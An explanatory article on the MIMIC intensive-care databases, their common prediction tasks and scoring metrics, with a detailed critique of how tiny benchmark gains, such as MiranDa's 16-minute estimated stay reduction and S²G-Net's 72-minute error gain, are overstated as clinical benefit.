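# Small gains on MIMIC benchmarks and claims of clinical benefit

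## MIMIC, its prediction tasks and the scores reported on them

MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a series of public databases of de-identified patient records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) build the databases with the hospital and share them with anyone who completes an approval process. Machine-learning researchers use the records to train models that predict, for example, which patients will die in hospital or how long a patient will stay, and to compare new models with older ones. The improvements are often very small, such as a few thousandths on an accuracy score or some minutes in the prediction of a stay lasting several days. Many papers still present them as a benefit to patients.

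### What the databases contain

MIMIC-III covers patients in intensive care units (ICUs) from 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 38,597 adults with 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 ICU stays, plus 7,870 newborns. The average admission has 4,579 charted observations, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and 380 laboratory results. The database also includes drugs, procedures, clinical notes, diagnosis billing codes and dates of death. The median ICU stay was 2.1 days and the median hospital stay 6.9 days, and 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death. The data came from two bedside record systems, the hospital's general records and a federal file of deaths.

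MIMIC-IV starts in 2008 and adds patients from the emergency department. The current version (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*) runs to 2022 and covers 364,627 people, of whom 223,452 had at least one hospital admission and 65,366 spent time in an ICU. The average length of stay varies greatly with the choice of patients. For an earlier version, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports a mean hospital stay of 4.5 days over all admissions and 11.0 days for ICU patients.

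MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap between 2008 and 2012. The MIMIC team issued new patient numbers for MIMIC-IV, so nobody outside the team can match the people who appear in both. If a model is trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV, some of the same patients may therefore appear in the training and test data, unless its developers use the subset of MIMIC-III that the team released to avoid this. To protect privacy, the team also shifted each patient's dates by a random amount but kept the intervals between them, so lengths of stay are unchanged.

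Researchers apply for access to MIMIC through PhysioNet, the repository that hosts it. Applicants take a course on research with human participants and sign an agreement not to identify anyone or pass the data on. PhysioNet warned in June 2026 that staffing changes would delay approvals significantly. It also advises researchers to run language models on their own machines, because sending MIMIC records to an online service can breach the agreement. Under the PhysioNet licence, users agree to publish the code behind their papers.

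MIMIC dominates mostly because it is easy to access. In 2016 it was the only freely accessible critical-care database of its kind. Others followed, including eICU, which covers stays at 208 US hospitals, but MIMIC remained the most used. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* (Kallout, Lamer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,307 clinical studies that used open ICU databases up to August 2022. Of these, 905 used MIMIC-III, 197 used MIMIC-IV and 196 used eICU. In Foehringer Merchant's article *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*, Ziad Obermeyer, an associate professor at UC Berkeley's School of Public Health, says that slow and expensive access to data holds research back more often than a lack of ideas does. But because MIMIC's data come from one hospital, that hospital's habits of treating, coding and discharging patients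 shape every result.

### The usual tasks

The most common prediction target is death, which was the main outcome in 878 of the studies that Kallout and colleagues reviewed, compared with 27 for length of stay (LOS). Other common tasks are predicting readmission, warning of deterioration, assigning diagnosis groups (phenotyping) and recommending drugs.

Papers that use the same task name often define the task differently. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) defines hospital mortality as death during the current admission, predicted at admission. *ReToP* (2026) defines mortality as death during the patient's next hospital visit. Readmission means a return within 30 days in the first paper and within 15 days in *ReToP*. *Amplifying Prominent Representations in Multimodal Learning via Variational Dirichlet Process* (2025) also uses 30 days but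 counts patients who died in hospital as readmitted. Length of stay can be predicted as a number of days, a class such as "three to four days", or, as in *ReToP*, a yes-or-no answer to whether the stay will exceed seven days. It can refer to the ICU stay or the whole hospital stay. Scores from papers with different definitions are not comparable.

Drug recommendation scores need particular caution because they measure agreement with what doctors prescribed. In *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026), the task is to reconstruct the set of drugs recorded for a patient's last visit from the diagnoses and earlier history. A model would get a perfect score by copying the doctors' prescribing, including their mistakes, and would lose points for proposing a better drug.

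### The Harutyunyan benchmark

In *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data* (2020), Bellamy, Beam and Celi defined a benchmark task as a public dataset with a fixed division into training and test data, a precise prediction task, and a score chosen in advance. Very few proposals for structured medical records had all three. One benchmark on MIMIC-III offered six sets of input variables and eight definitions of mortality, so hardly any two papers using it reported the same experiment.

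In *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (2019), Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues introduced the benchmark that allowed direct comparison. They took 42,276 ICU stays of 33,798 adults from MIMIC-III, leaving out admissions with more than one ICU stay, and reduced the records to 17 clinical variables, such as temperature, oxygen saturation and the Glasgow Coma Scale. They set aside a fixed 15% of patients as the test set and defined four tasks.

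| Task | The model sees | It predicts | Main score | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-hospital mortality | First 48 hours in the ICU | Death before hospital discharge | AUROC | 3,236 stays |
| Decompensation | All data so far, every hour | Death within 24 hours | AUROC | 523,208 hourly points |
| Length of stay | All data so far, every hour | Remaining ICU time, in ten classes | Weighted kappa | 525,912 hourly points |
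| Phenotyping | The whole ICU stay | Which of 25 conditions the patient had | Average AUROC | 6,281 stays |

The ten LOS classes are one for stays of less than a day, one for each of the next seven days, one for stays of one to two weeks, and one for stays of more than two weeks. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose these classes because hospitals bill by the day and treat very long stays as exceptions.

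Two of the tasks are further from clinical practice than their names suggest. "Decompensation" normally means rapid worsening, but MIMIC-III has no reliable label for that, so the benchmark uses death within a day instead, which its designers acknowledge is not the same thing. The phenotype labels are billing codes without timestamps, so the model classifies a stay after it has ended, when a diagnosis can no longer guide the treatment.

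Recent papers still use this design. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) reuses all four tasks and the ten classes, and *LLM4EHR* (2026) rebuilds the 25 conditions for MIMIC-IV. But Bellamy and colleagues found that only 19 of the roughly 190 papers that had cited the benchmark by 2020 kept its set-up unchanged, and they saw little progress across those 19.

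### The scores

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who has the outcome than for a random patient who does not.

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without

Suppose two patients who died had predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and four survivors had 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives eight pairs. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/8 = 0.875.

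Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. The logistic regression model in the Harutyunyan benchmark consistently overestimated the risk of death, but its AUROC does not reflect this.

**The area under the precision-recall curve** (AUPRC) concentrates on the patients a model flags. Precision (P) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall (R) is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Going down the list from the highest risk to the lowest, a common way to compute the area is:

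AUPRC = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

In the same example, precision is 1/1 at the first death in the ranking and 2/3 at the second. Each death adds half of the recall, so AUPRC is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3 = 0.83.

Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of patients who have the outcome. In the Harutyunyan benchmark, that share is about 0.13 for mortality and 0.02 for decompensation, so an AUPRC of 0.3 would be poor on some tasks and respectable on others.

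Three scores apply when a model predicts a number, such as length of stay in days. **Mean absolute error** (MAE), which some length-of-stay papers call MAD, is the average distance between the predicted and true values. **Mean squared error** (MSE) is the average of the squared distances. **R²** compares the model's squared errors with those of a model that predicts the mean of the true values for every patient.

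MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|

MSE = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² ÷ Σ (y − ȳ)²

If three stays last 2, 3 and 10 days and a model predicts 3, 3 and 6 days, the absolute errors are 1, 0 and 4 days. The mean absolute error (MAE) is then 5/3 = 1.67 days, the mean squared error (MSE) is 17/3 = 5.67 squared days, and R² is 1 − 17/38 = 0.55.

The single long stay accounts for 16 of the 17 units of squared error. Real lengths of stay also have a long tail, which is why Harutyunyan's team considered MSE a poor guide to performance on LOS. An R² of 0 means the model did no better than predicting the mean, and a negative value means it did worse.

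**Weighted kappa** suits ordered classes. It compares the average distance between true and predicted classes (Dₒ) with the average distance expected if the predictions were shuffled among the patients (Dₑ). With linear weights, an error of two classes counts twice as much as an error of one.

κ = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

If four patients belong to classes 1, 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts 1, 2, 2 and 3, Dₒ is 1/4 = 0.25. Shuffling the predictions gives a Dₑ of 14/16 = 0.875, so kappa is 1 − 0.25/0.875 = 0.71.

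The best model by kappa can differ from the best by MAE. Among the neural networks that Harutyunyan's team trained to predict remaining LOS as a number, the one with the best kappa (0.433) had the worst MAE (94.7 hours). The network with the best MAE (94.0 hours) had a kappa of 0.426.

**Jaccard similarity** is the usual score for drug recommendation. It is the number of drugs in both the true set Y and the predicted set Ŷ, divided by the number in either set.

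J = |Y ∩ Ŷ| ÷ |Y ∪ Ŷ|

Say a patient received drugs A, B, C and D, and the model proposed B, C, D, E and F. The two sets share three of six distinct drugs, so the Jaccard score (J) is 0.5.

*DNMDR* (2025) averages this over all visits and also reports the rate of known harmful interactions among the recommended drugs. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (2026) computes it for each visit, with 151 possible drugs. Both papers weight every drug equally, so missing a laxative affects the score as much as missing an anticoagulant.

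### Terms for uncertainty and size

The **standard deviation** measures how far values spread around their mean. Hospital stays in version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV had a mean length of 4.5 days and a standard deviation of 6.6 days. Papers also report the standard deviation of a model's score over several training runs, which measures variation between runs rather than between patients.

The **standard error** is the uncertainty of an average. For independent values it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number. With 431,231 admissions that comes to 0.01 days, or about 14 minutes. (The true figure is somewhat larger, since many patients were admitted more than once.)

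A **95% confidence interval** is a range calculated by a method that, over repeated samples, would produce ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. For an average, it extends about two standard errors on either side. For scores such as AUROC, many researchers use the bootstrap. They create thousands of new test sets by drawing cases at random from the original, with repeats allowed, then recompute the score on each and keep the middle 95% of the results.

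A **p-value** is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. It is not the probability that the finding is a fluke, and a small p-value does not mean a large difference. **Effect size** is how large the difference is, measured in units such as days, deaths or standard deviations.

In a large database, a difference can be statistically significant but very small. If the 431,231 MIMIC admissions were split into halves, a one-hour difference between their mean stays would give a p-value of about 0.04, which most journals would call significant, but an effect size of only 0.006 standard deviations.

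### From the table to the bedside

Suppose a paper reports an AUROC of 0.850 for an established model and 0.853 for a new one, and concludes that the new model can improve care. A reader who accepts this conclusion makes four inferences, any one of which can be wrong even if the others are right.

1. The difference is real. It would appear again with other patients from the same hospital, or after training both models again from a different random start.
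2. The new method caused it. The two models had the same patients and inputs and equally careful tuning, and neither had access to information from after the moment of prediction.
3. It is large enough to matter. Some decision would change, and the change would be worth the cost of replacing the old model.
4. Using the model would help patients. Doctors would have to see the prediction in time, act on it, and have a treatment or a plan that works better for knowing it. MIMIC has no record of this, because the hospital treated these patients without the model.

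## A worked case: a model reported to shorten stays by 16 minutes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report that the drugs recommended by their model, MiranDa, go with stays about 16 minutes shorter than those for a baseline model's recommendations. They interpret the difference as "enhanced therapeutic effectiveness". No patient took the recommended drugs. The 16 minutes is the difference between the two models' average **estimated length of stay** (ELOS), a new score derived from the recorded stays of other patients.

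### The case for scoring drugs by outcome

Wang and colleagues object to the usual scores, which measure agreement with recorded prescriptions, because those prescriptions may be wrong. They cite research in which over 40% of medical specialists made prescribing errors. A model trained on such records learns the most common drug combinations, which are not necessarily the best ones. They also distrust scores based on the rate of harmful drug interactions. Side effects range from mild discomfort to severe toxicity and vary with a patient's genes, so a lower rate does not guarantee a safer prescription.

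The objection still applies to current work. In November 2026, *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* reported a gain of 0.0226 in average precision over a rival model on MIMIC-IV. The 95% confidence interval, based on 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the test patients, was 0.0212 to 0.0242. This is good evidence of closer agreement with the recorded prescriptions, but not of clinical benefit.

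Length of stay is at least a patient outcome, so a score based on it could in principle favour a better drug over the one the doctor chose. The difficulty is estimating how long a patient's stay would have been with drugs the patient never took.

### How ELOS is calculated

MiranDa takes in a patient's laboratory results, procedures, demographic details and diagnosis billing codes. It outputs a set of drugs, chosen from 197 classes in the MIMIC-III version. Calculating ELOS for that set takes four steps.

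1. Search the entire dataset for stays with exactly the same procedures, by patients of similar age.
2. Compare the drugs in each of those stays with the model's set, using cosine similarity.
3. Keep up to 50 stays with the highest similarity, as long as they exceed a fixed threshold.
4. Average the lengths of those stays.

For two lists of drugs, cosine similarity is:

similarity = shared drugs ÷ √(drugs in the first list × drugs in the second list)

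If the model proposes drugs A, B, C and D, and a past patient received A, B, C and E, the similarity is 3/√16 = 0.75. If three past stays qualify, lasting 6, 9 and 12 days, ELOS is their mean, 9 days. If another model proposes slightly different drugs, a different patient's 9-day stay might replace the 12-day one among the closest matches, which would improve ELOS to 8 days.

The baseline is the same neural network, trained only to reproduce the recorded prescriptions. MiranDa adds a second training phase meant to steer it towards drugs with a shorter ELOS. The published formulas leave some doubt about how this works, because they define the "reward" as the real stay minus ELOS, and the text gives the goal as minimising it. Since the real stay is fixed, minimising the reward would make ELOS longer. This may only be a sign error in the write-up.

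ELOS also has no gradient, the slope a training program uses to work out how to adjust a model, because it comes from a search through records. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe ELOS as a "perturbation" that changes the adjustments indirectly. But in ordinary gradient training, adding a number without a gradient to the objective does not change the adjustments. The clearest role of ELOS in the formulas is to decide when extra training steps start and stop, so some of MiranDa's advantage could come from the extra training.

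### Why ELOS is not yet a counterfactual outcome

ELOS describes what happened to other patients who received similar drugs. Wang and colleagues call it a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to the same patient after a different decision. The two match only if the other patients resembled this patient in everything else that affects length of stay.

They often won't, because doctors give different drugs to sicker patients. The search matches patients on procedures, age and drugs, but not on diagnoses, laboratory results or severity. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this can matter in MIMIC-IV. It compared patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who were given the protein albumin with standard intravenous fluids against those given only the fluids. The albumin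 group was clearly sicker, with a mean organ failure score of 6.9 against 5.7, and 80.2% of its patients on drugs to raise blood pressure, against 41.7%.

Randomised trials had found that albumin had no overall effect on deaths, so Doutreligne and colleagues could check their methods against that result. Their best analysis reproduced it. Leaving out the laboratory measurements produced a sizeable bias, and one common form of patient matching gave implausibly high estimates. The ELOS search adjusts for much less than their best analysis did.

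The length of a stay also affects which drugs appear in the record. The drug lists cover a whole hospitalisation, so a patient who stays for three weeks has more time to receive a laxative or a second antibiotic than one who leaves after three days. Studies of survival have a related problem, since a patient has to live long enough to be given a drug. A different team, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), examined this problem in 10,156 MIMIC-IV patients in *Time-aligned association between ICU statin exposure and 28-day mortality in sepsis*. When they counted patients as treated if they were prescribed a statin at any time in the ICU, statins appeared to lower the death rate by 19%. Counting patients as treated only from their first prescription made little difference, perhaps because 86% of the prescriptions began within two days. But after they also adjusted for severity, laboratory results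 and treatments on the first day, the apparent reduction shrank to 5%, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 5% increase.

In their earlier matched comparison, the statin patients were less likely to die in the ICU but had longer ICU stays, with a median of 3.9 days against 3.2, so the drugs would have looked harmful if length of stay had been the only outcome measured.

ELOS does not account for deaths, because Wang and colleagues included only patients who left alive. Suppose ten patients receive a combination of drugs, and nine go home after 8 days and one after 30. Their average stay is 10.2 days. If a more dangerous combination killed the tenth patient, that stay would drop out of the data and the average would fall to 8 days, giving the more dangerous drugs the better ELOS. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* advises against both analysing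 only survivors and assigning the longest possible stay to everyone who died. In data on pneumonia patients, these two methods gave very different results. The paper recommends treating death and discharge as competing ways for a stay to end and reporting both.

Finally, the search covers the entire dataset, including the test patients. Wang and colleagues do not mention excluding a patient's own stay. That stay has the same procedures and age, so it always passes the first step. If the proposed drugs are the ones the patient received, it also matches perfectly on drugs. Patients had about six procedures on average, from nearly 2,000 possible codes, so some may have had few other matches or none.

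This could explain a result that the paper presents as validation. For the drugs that doctors actually gave in MIMIC-III, ELOS averaged 11.088 days, and the real stays averaged 11.087. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that ELOS is reliable enough for clinical use and causal inference, but the averages would probably have been close even if the individual estimates were poor. If two matched patients stayed 2 and 20 days, estimating the pair's average of 11 days for each leaves the overall average unchanged, although both estimates are wrong by 9 days. Predicting 11.087 days for every patient would also have matched the real average.

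Both averages varied by 0.141 days from one test set to another. Averaging over many different patients should have made the estimates vary less than real stays do. The equal variation suggests that many patients matched mainly with themselves, though the published figures are not enough to prove it.

Even without these faults, the matching itself would introduce error. Bouman, Moser and colleagues (2025) measured that error with Swiss hospital records in *ICD-10 code embedding for patient matching*. They picked a random quarter of the patients with a given diagnosis, called them "treated", and matched each one to a similar patient. The "treated" patients had received no particular treatment, so the two groups should have had equal stays. For one type of heart failure, a standard matching method left a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The best method left 0.01 to 0.03 across four diagnoses,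 some of it due to chance.

The standard deviation of hospital stays in MIMIC-IV is 6.6 days, so equivalent errors there would be about 1.3 days for the standard method and 1.6 to 4.8 hours for the best one. Part of the error would cancel out in a comparison of two models that use the same search. The part that depends on which drugs each model proposes would remain, and 16 minutes of it would be enough to account for MiranDa's whole advantage.

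ELOS would be more credible if it left out the patient's own record, drew only on the training data, matched on severity at admission and used only drugs given early in the stay, and if deaths were reported alongside it. It would also need a test like the one with albumin, on a treatment whose effect is known from trials.

### The results in days, minutes and patients

| Average, in days | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
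|---|---|---|
| Real length of stay | 11.087 ± 0.141 | 6.653 |
| ELOS for the doctors' drugs | 11.088 ± 0.141 | 6.651 |
| ELOS for MiranDa's drugs | 11.126 ± 0.155 | 6.844 |
| ELOS for the baseline's drugs | 11.137 ± 0.153 | 6.852 |

The ± values appear to be standard deviations over 30 random divisions of MIMIC-III into training, validation and test data. The MIMIC-IV results have none because Wang and colleagues divided that dataset only once. They describe length of stay sometimes as time in hospital and sometimes as time in the ICU, but an average of 11 days fits time in hospital much better, since the median ICU stay in MIMIC-III is 2.1 days.

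A shift in an average stay is easy to convert:

minutes per patient = shift in days × 1,440

patients per day saved = 1 ÷ shift in days

On MIMIC-III, MiranDa's ELOS is 0.011 day shorter than the baseline's. That is 15.8 minutes, or 0.1% of the average stay, and is equivalent to one patient in about 91 leaving a day earlier. On MIMIC-IV, the difference is 0.008 day, which is 11.5 minutes, equivalent to one patient in 125 leaving a day earlier.

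An average doesn't show which patients would benefit or whether some would stay longer, which a hospital would want to know. An average reduction of 0.011 day (16 minutes) would also result if one patient in 30 left a day earlier and one in 45 left a day later.

The MIMIC-IV figure is uncertain because the paper gives two values for MiranDa's ELOS, 6.844 days in the table and 6.833 in the text. They differ by 0.011 day, which is more than the 0.008-day gain over the baseline in the table. With the value in the text, the gain would be 27 minutes. The AUROC in the text also differs from the one in the table, so the text may describe another run of the model.

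The comparison with the doctors is more damaging to the claim. ELOS is longer for MiranDa's drugs than for the drugs doctors actually gave, by 55 minutes in MIMIC-III and 4.6 hours in MIMIC-IV. The reported gain is therefore only over a weaker model, and the results give no reason to expect shorter stays than patients already had. The comparison does not prove that the doctors chose better drugs, because a patient's own record may bring ELOS for the doctors' drugs closer to the real stay.

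The gain may not be independent of the agreement scores that ELOS was meant to improve on. MiranDa's Jaccard similarity with the doctors' prescriptions also rose, from 46.97% to 47.24% on MIMIC-III and from 40.43% to 41.09% on MIMIC-IV. The doctors' drugs have the shortest ELOS, so a model could shorten its ELOS just by copying the doctors more closely.

Wang and colleagues do report one group in which the model seems to do better than the doctors. In these 142 stays, by patients with conditions such as heart failure and kidney disease, MiranDa's ELOS appears to be 51 minutes below the real average, and the baseline's was 41 minutes below. This is weak evidence of an advantage over doctors, because the group was one of ten that they formed from the model's own recommendations, using a single split of the data.

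The MiranDa paper acknowledges in its discussion that confounding and selection bias remain and that the model has not reached the level of human doctors. Its abstract is less cautious, concluding that MiranDa "enhanced medication efficacy".

### Whether whole days can show a gain of minutes

Wang and colleagues recorded stays in whole days. They argue that an improvement on such a coarse measure shows that the model can find patterns leading to shorter stays, and implies "a potentially even greater impact when considered at the hour-level". The argument is partly right. Averages of whole numbers can differ by much less than one. For example, the average number of children per family can differ by 0.01 between two countries.

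Suppose a treatment shortened every stay by 15.8 minutes, which is 1/91 of a day. After rounding to whole days, most stays would keep the same value, but about one in 91 would cross a rounding boundary and count as a full day shorter. The average of the rounded stays would therefore fall by 0.011 day, as would the average of the exact stays.

This works if the rounding errors are spread evenly over the day. In that case, *Sample variance of rounded variables* (2021) gives their standard deviation as 0.29 of a unit, or about 7 hours for a stay in whole days. Over a MIMIC-III test set of roughly 5,400 stays, rounding would shift the average by about 6 minutes. The real average stay varied by over 3 hours between test sets because the patients were different, so rounding is a minor source of error here.

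The same calculation shows why the effect should not grow when stays are measured in hours. Exact times would remove some noise, but the expected difference would still be 15.8 minutes. The observed difference could be larger or smaller, and Wang and colleagues could have measured it, because MIMIC's date shifts preserve the intervals between events. *A predictive model for the early identification of patients at risk* did measure ICU stays to the minute, because earlier studies had found this more accurate than counting calendar days. Wang and colleagues chose days to reduce the influence of factors unrelated to clinical decisions. That is a reasonable choice, but it is then odd to expect a larger clinical effect in hours.

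A precise estimate also can't show what caused a difference. If MiranDa's drugs were slightly more typical of patients with milder illness, its ELOS would be shorter for that reason alone, and a larger sample would only measure the bias more precisely. Wang and colleagues recognise that the model could favour treatments for milder conditions and argue that the first phase of training prevents this. But a very small bias would be enough to produce the 16-minute difference. Replacing one retrieved stay in every 1,000 with one that was 11 days shorter would lower the average by 0.011 day, or about 16 minutes.

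Sample size doesn't determine whether a difference matters either. A randomised trial would need millions of patients to detect a 16-minute difference reliably, and a hospital would still have to decide whether a reduction of 16 minutes was useful.

### Where the 150,000 events come from

Wang and colleagues describe the 15.8 minutes as a gain across "an aggregate of 150,000 hospitalization events", but their MIMIC-III sample has only 35,926 stays. Each of the 30 test sets contains about 15% of these, or 5,389 stays. Together the sets add up to roughly 160,000, so the average stay is counted four or five times. The repetition makes the result less dependent on one lucky split of the data, but it adds no patients. Because the test sets share stays, the 30 results are also not independent, although the paper's significance test assumes they are.

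The number of patients is also unclear, with 6,154 in the text and 28,345 in the table. The smaller figure is probably a copying error, since it is also the table's count of distinct diagnosis codes. The paper's highlights misstate the validation result as a difference of "approximately 0.01 day (1.4 minutes)". A hundredth of a day is 14.4 minutes, and the main text correctly gives 0.001 day. Neither mistake changes the comparison between the models, but the decimal error matters because the claimed reduction in stay is only 16 minutes.

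Even if the gain were real and applied to all 35,926 stays, it would have saved about 395 patient-days. MIMIC-III covers about 11 years, so that is equivalent to freeing roughly a tenth of one hospital bed over that period.

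## Reading errors in length-of-stay prediction in days and hours

MiranDa recommended drugs and was meant to shorten stays. Most length-of-stay papers only forecast when patients will leave. In those papers, a fall of 0.05 day in mean absolute error (MAE) means that the forecasts were closer to the actual lengths of stay, not that patients went home earlier.

Finding out how to shorten stays takes a different kind of study from forecasting. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) simulates MIMIC-IV patients under a given discharge strategy and estimates their average ICU stay and their deaths within 90 days. A forecasting paper does not estimate either outcome under a discharge strategy. In *Length of Stay prediction for Hospital Management using Domain Adaptation*, Wamba Momo, Moorosi and colleagues (2023) argue that forecasts cannot ethically replace the head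 of a unit in deciding on discharge. They see such models as useful for planning beds and staff, so readers should judge a gain in accuracy by how much it helps with that planning.

### A gap of 72 minutes

*Bridging Graph and State-Space Modeling for Intensive Care Unit Length of Stay* (Zi, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025) presents S²G-Net, a neural network that predicts the total length of an ICU stay from the first 48 hours of data. It combines a model of each patient's measurements over time with a graph linking similar patients, partly by their diagnosis codes. The paper compares S²G-Net with 15 other models on 65,347 MIMIC-IV stays. The strongest of these was GraphGPS, another graph network. The comparison also included XGBoost, a standard method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

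| Score | S²G-Net | GraphGPS | XGBoost | Gain over GraphGPS | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, days | 1.88 ± 0.02 | 1.93 ± 0.05 | 1.96 ± 0.01 | 0.05 day (72 minutes) | 2.6% |
| Root of MSE, days | 3.77 | 3.88 | 4.16 | 0.11 day (2.6 hours) | 2.8% |
| MSE, squared days | 14.25 ± 0.18 | 15.08 ± 0.24 | 17.32 ± 0.03 | 0.83 | 5.5% |
| R² | 0.43 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 0.32 ± 0.00 | 0.03 | 7.5% |

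The ± values are standard deviations over five runs. The paper marks the gains in mean squared error (MSE), R² and kappa as statistically significant, but not the 72-minute difference.

The paper's text gives the gain as 7.5%, the largest percentage in the table. All four rows describe the same predictions. R² is a rescaled MSE, so the gains in MSE and R² are a single finding. Taking the square root of the MSE converts it back to days and roughly halves the percentage gain. A relative gain in R² also depends heavily on the baseline. The same increase of 0.03 would be a 30% improvement on a baseline R² of 0.10.

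The average ICU stay in this cohort was 3.5 days, with a standard deviation of 5.1 days. The 72 minutes are 1.4% of the average stay and about a hundredth of a standard deviation. S²G-Net's forecasts are still off by 45 hours on average. Its MAE is 1.9 hours lower than that of XGBoost, which had a lower MAE than every other neural network in the comparison except GraphGPS.

An R² of 0.43 is good for this field. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports 0.19 for a linear model, 0.21 for a single decision tree and 0.32 for an ensemble of 1,000 trees on 21,023 ICU admissions from MIMIC-III, though the cohorts differ, so the comparison is rough. Even with an R² of 0.43, the root mean squared error is only about a quarter smaller than it would be if the model predicted the mean stay for every patient.

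Half of the stays in the cohort lasted less than 46 hours, so more than half of the patients had left before the 48 hours of input data were complete. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports a similar proportion in MIMIC-IV, where only 31,142 of 65,366 first ICU stays by adults lasted at least 48 hours. A bed manager would need forecasts only for patients still in the ICU at 48 hours, and Zi and colleagues give no separate error for them. That error could be much larger than the overall MAE of 1.88 days. If the model had made no errors on the shorter stays, its MAE on the rest would be about 3.9 days.

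### Skewed stays and the choice of score

Most ICU stays are short and a few are very long, so the best forecast depends on the error metric, even for a model that predicts the same stay for every patient. Suppose five patients stay 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 days. Predicting the median of 2 days for all of them gives the lowest mean absolute error, while predicting the mean of 4 days gives the lowest mean squared error.

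| Prediction for all five | MAE, days | MSE, squared days | Total bed-days predicted (true total: 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 days | 2.8 | 24.8 | 10 |
| Mean, 4 days | 3.6 | 20.8 | 20 |

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains that squared error (MSE) rewards predicting the mean, while absolute error (MAE) rewards predicting the median. Absolute percentage error, another common score, favours forecasts that are far too low. The paper recommends either specifying the score in advance or saying whether the forecast should be a mean, a median or something else.

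Because squared error gives long stays so much weight, a single patient could account for S²G-Net's lead in MSE. The test set had 9,803 stays, so the lead of 0.83 adds up to about 8,100 squared days. The longest stay in the cohort was 140 days. If that patient was in the test set, raising the forecast for that stay from 10 to 50 days would cut the total squared error by 130² − 90² = 8,800 squared days, more than the whole lead. It would lower the MAE by only six minutes. Zi and colleagues also chose their model's settings by R² on the validation data, which may partly explain why its gains are clearer on R² and MSE than on MAE.

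Log error works the other way, because it compares the logarithms of the predicted and true stays:

squared log error = (log ŷ − log y)²

Mean squared logarithmic error measures how far off a forecast is in proportion to the stay. Predicting one day too many adds about 200 times as much to the error on a 1-day stay as on a 20-day stay, so a model can score well by being accurate on short stays. For a 10-day stay, forecasts of 5 and 20 days get the same log error, though one is off by 5 days and the other by 10. Some papers add one day to both the predicted and actual stays before taking logarithms, which reduces the penalty on the shortest stays, so their scores can't be compared with those of papers that don't.

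Weighted kappa depends on where the classes begin and end. In the ten classes of the Harutyunyan benchmark, a forecast of 13 days for a 9-day stay counts as correct because one class runs from 8 to 14 days, while a forecast of 3.1 days for a 2.9-day stay counts as an error. In *Temporal Pointwise Convolutional Networks for Length of Stay Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, Rocheteau, Liò and Hyland (2021) report that their model, TPC, was less accurate on MIMIC-IV than on eICU by MAE (2.39 days against 1.78) but had a higher kappa (0.78 against 0.58). They explain that MIMIC-IV has more very long stays, which a model can place in the wide top classes without being precise.

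Which model ranks worst can depend on the score used. In *LLM4EHR*, XGBoost had the highest MAE of nine models, at 4.05 days, while no other model exceeded 2.66. But it ranked seventh on R², ahead of a linear model and an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences.

### How the loss function moves the results

A model is trained to minimise a loss function, which may differ from the score in the results table. Rocheteau and colleagues trained the same models on eICU with two losses, squared error and squared log error, and changed nothing else.

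| Model | MAE with squared loss, days | MAE with log loss, days | R² with squared loss | R² with log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.57 | 2.39 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Transformer | 2.51 | 2.36 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| TPC | 2.21 | 1.78 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Switching the LSTM's loss from squared error to log error lowered its MAE by 4.3 hours but cut its R² by almost half. When both models used the log loss, replacing the LSTM with a transformer, a newer type of network, lowered MAE by only 43 minutes. So if a new model is trained on log error and its baseline on squared error, the new model's MAE can be several hours lower because of the loss alone.

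When every model used the log loss, TPC still beat the transformer by 14 hours on eICU and 30 hours on MIMIC-IV, so its lead doesn't come from the choice of loss, and large gains in this field are possible. Rocheteau and colleagues put the improvement at 18–68%. The low end matches squared error on eICU and the high end matches log error on MIMIC-IV, so a percentage means little unless the paper names the metric.

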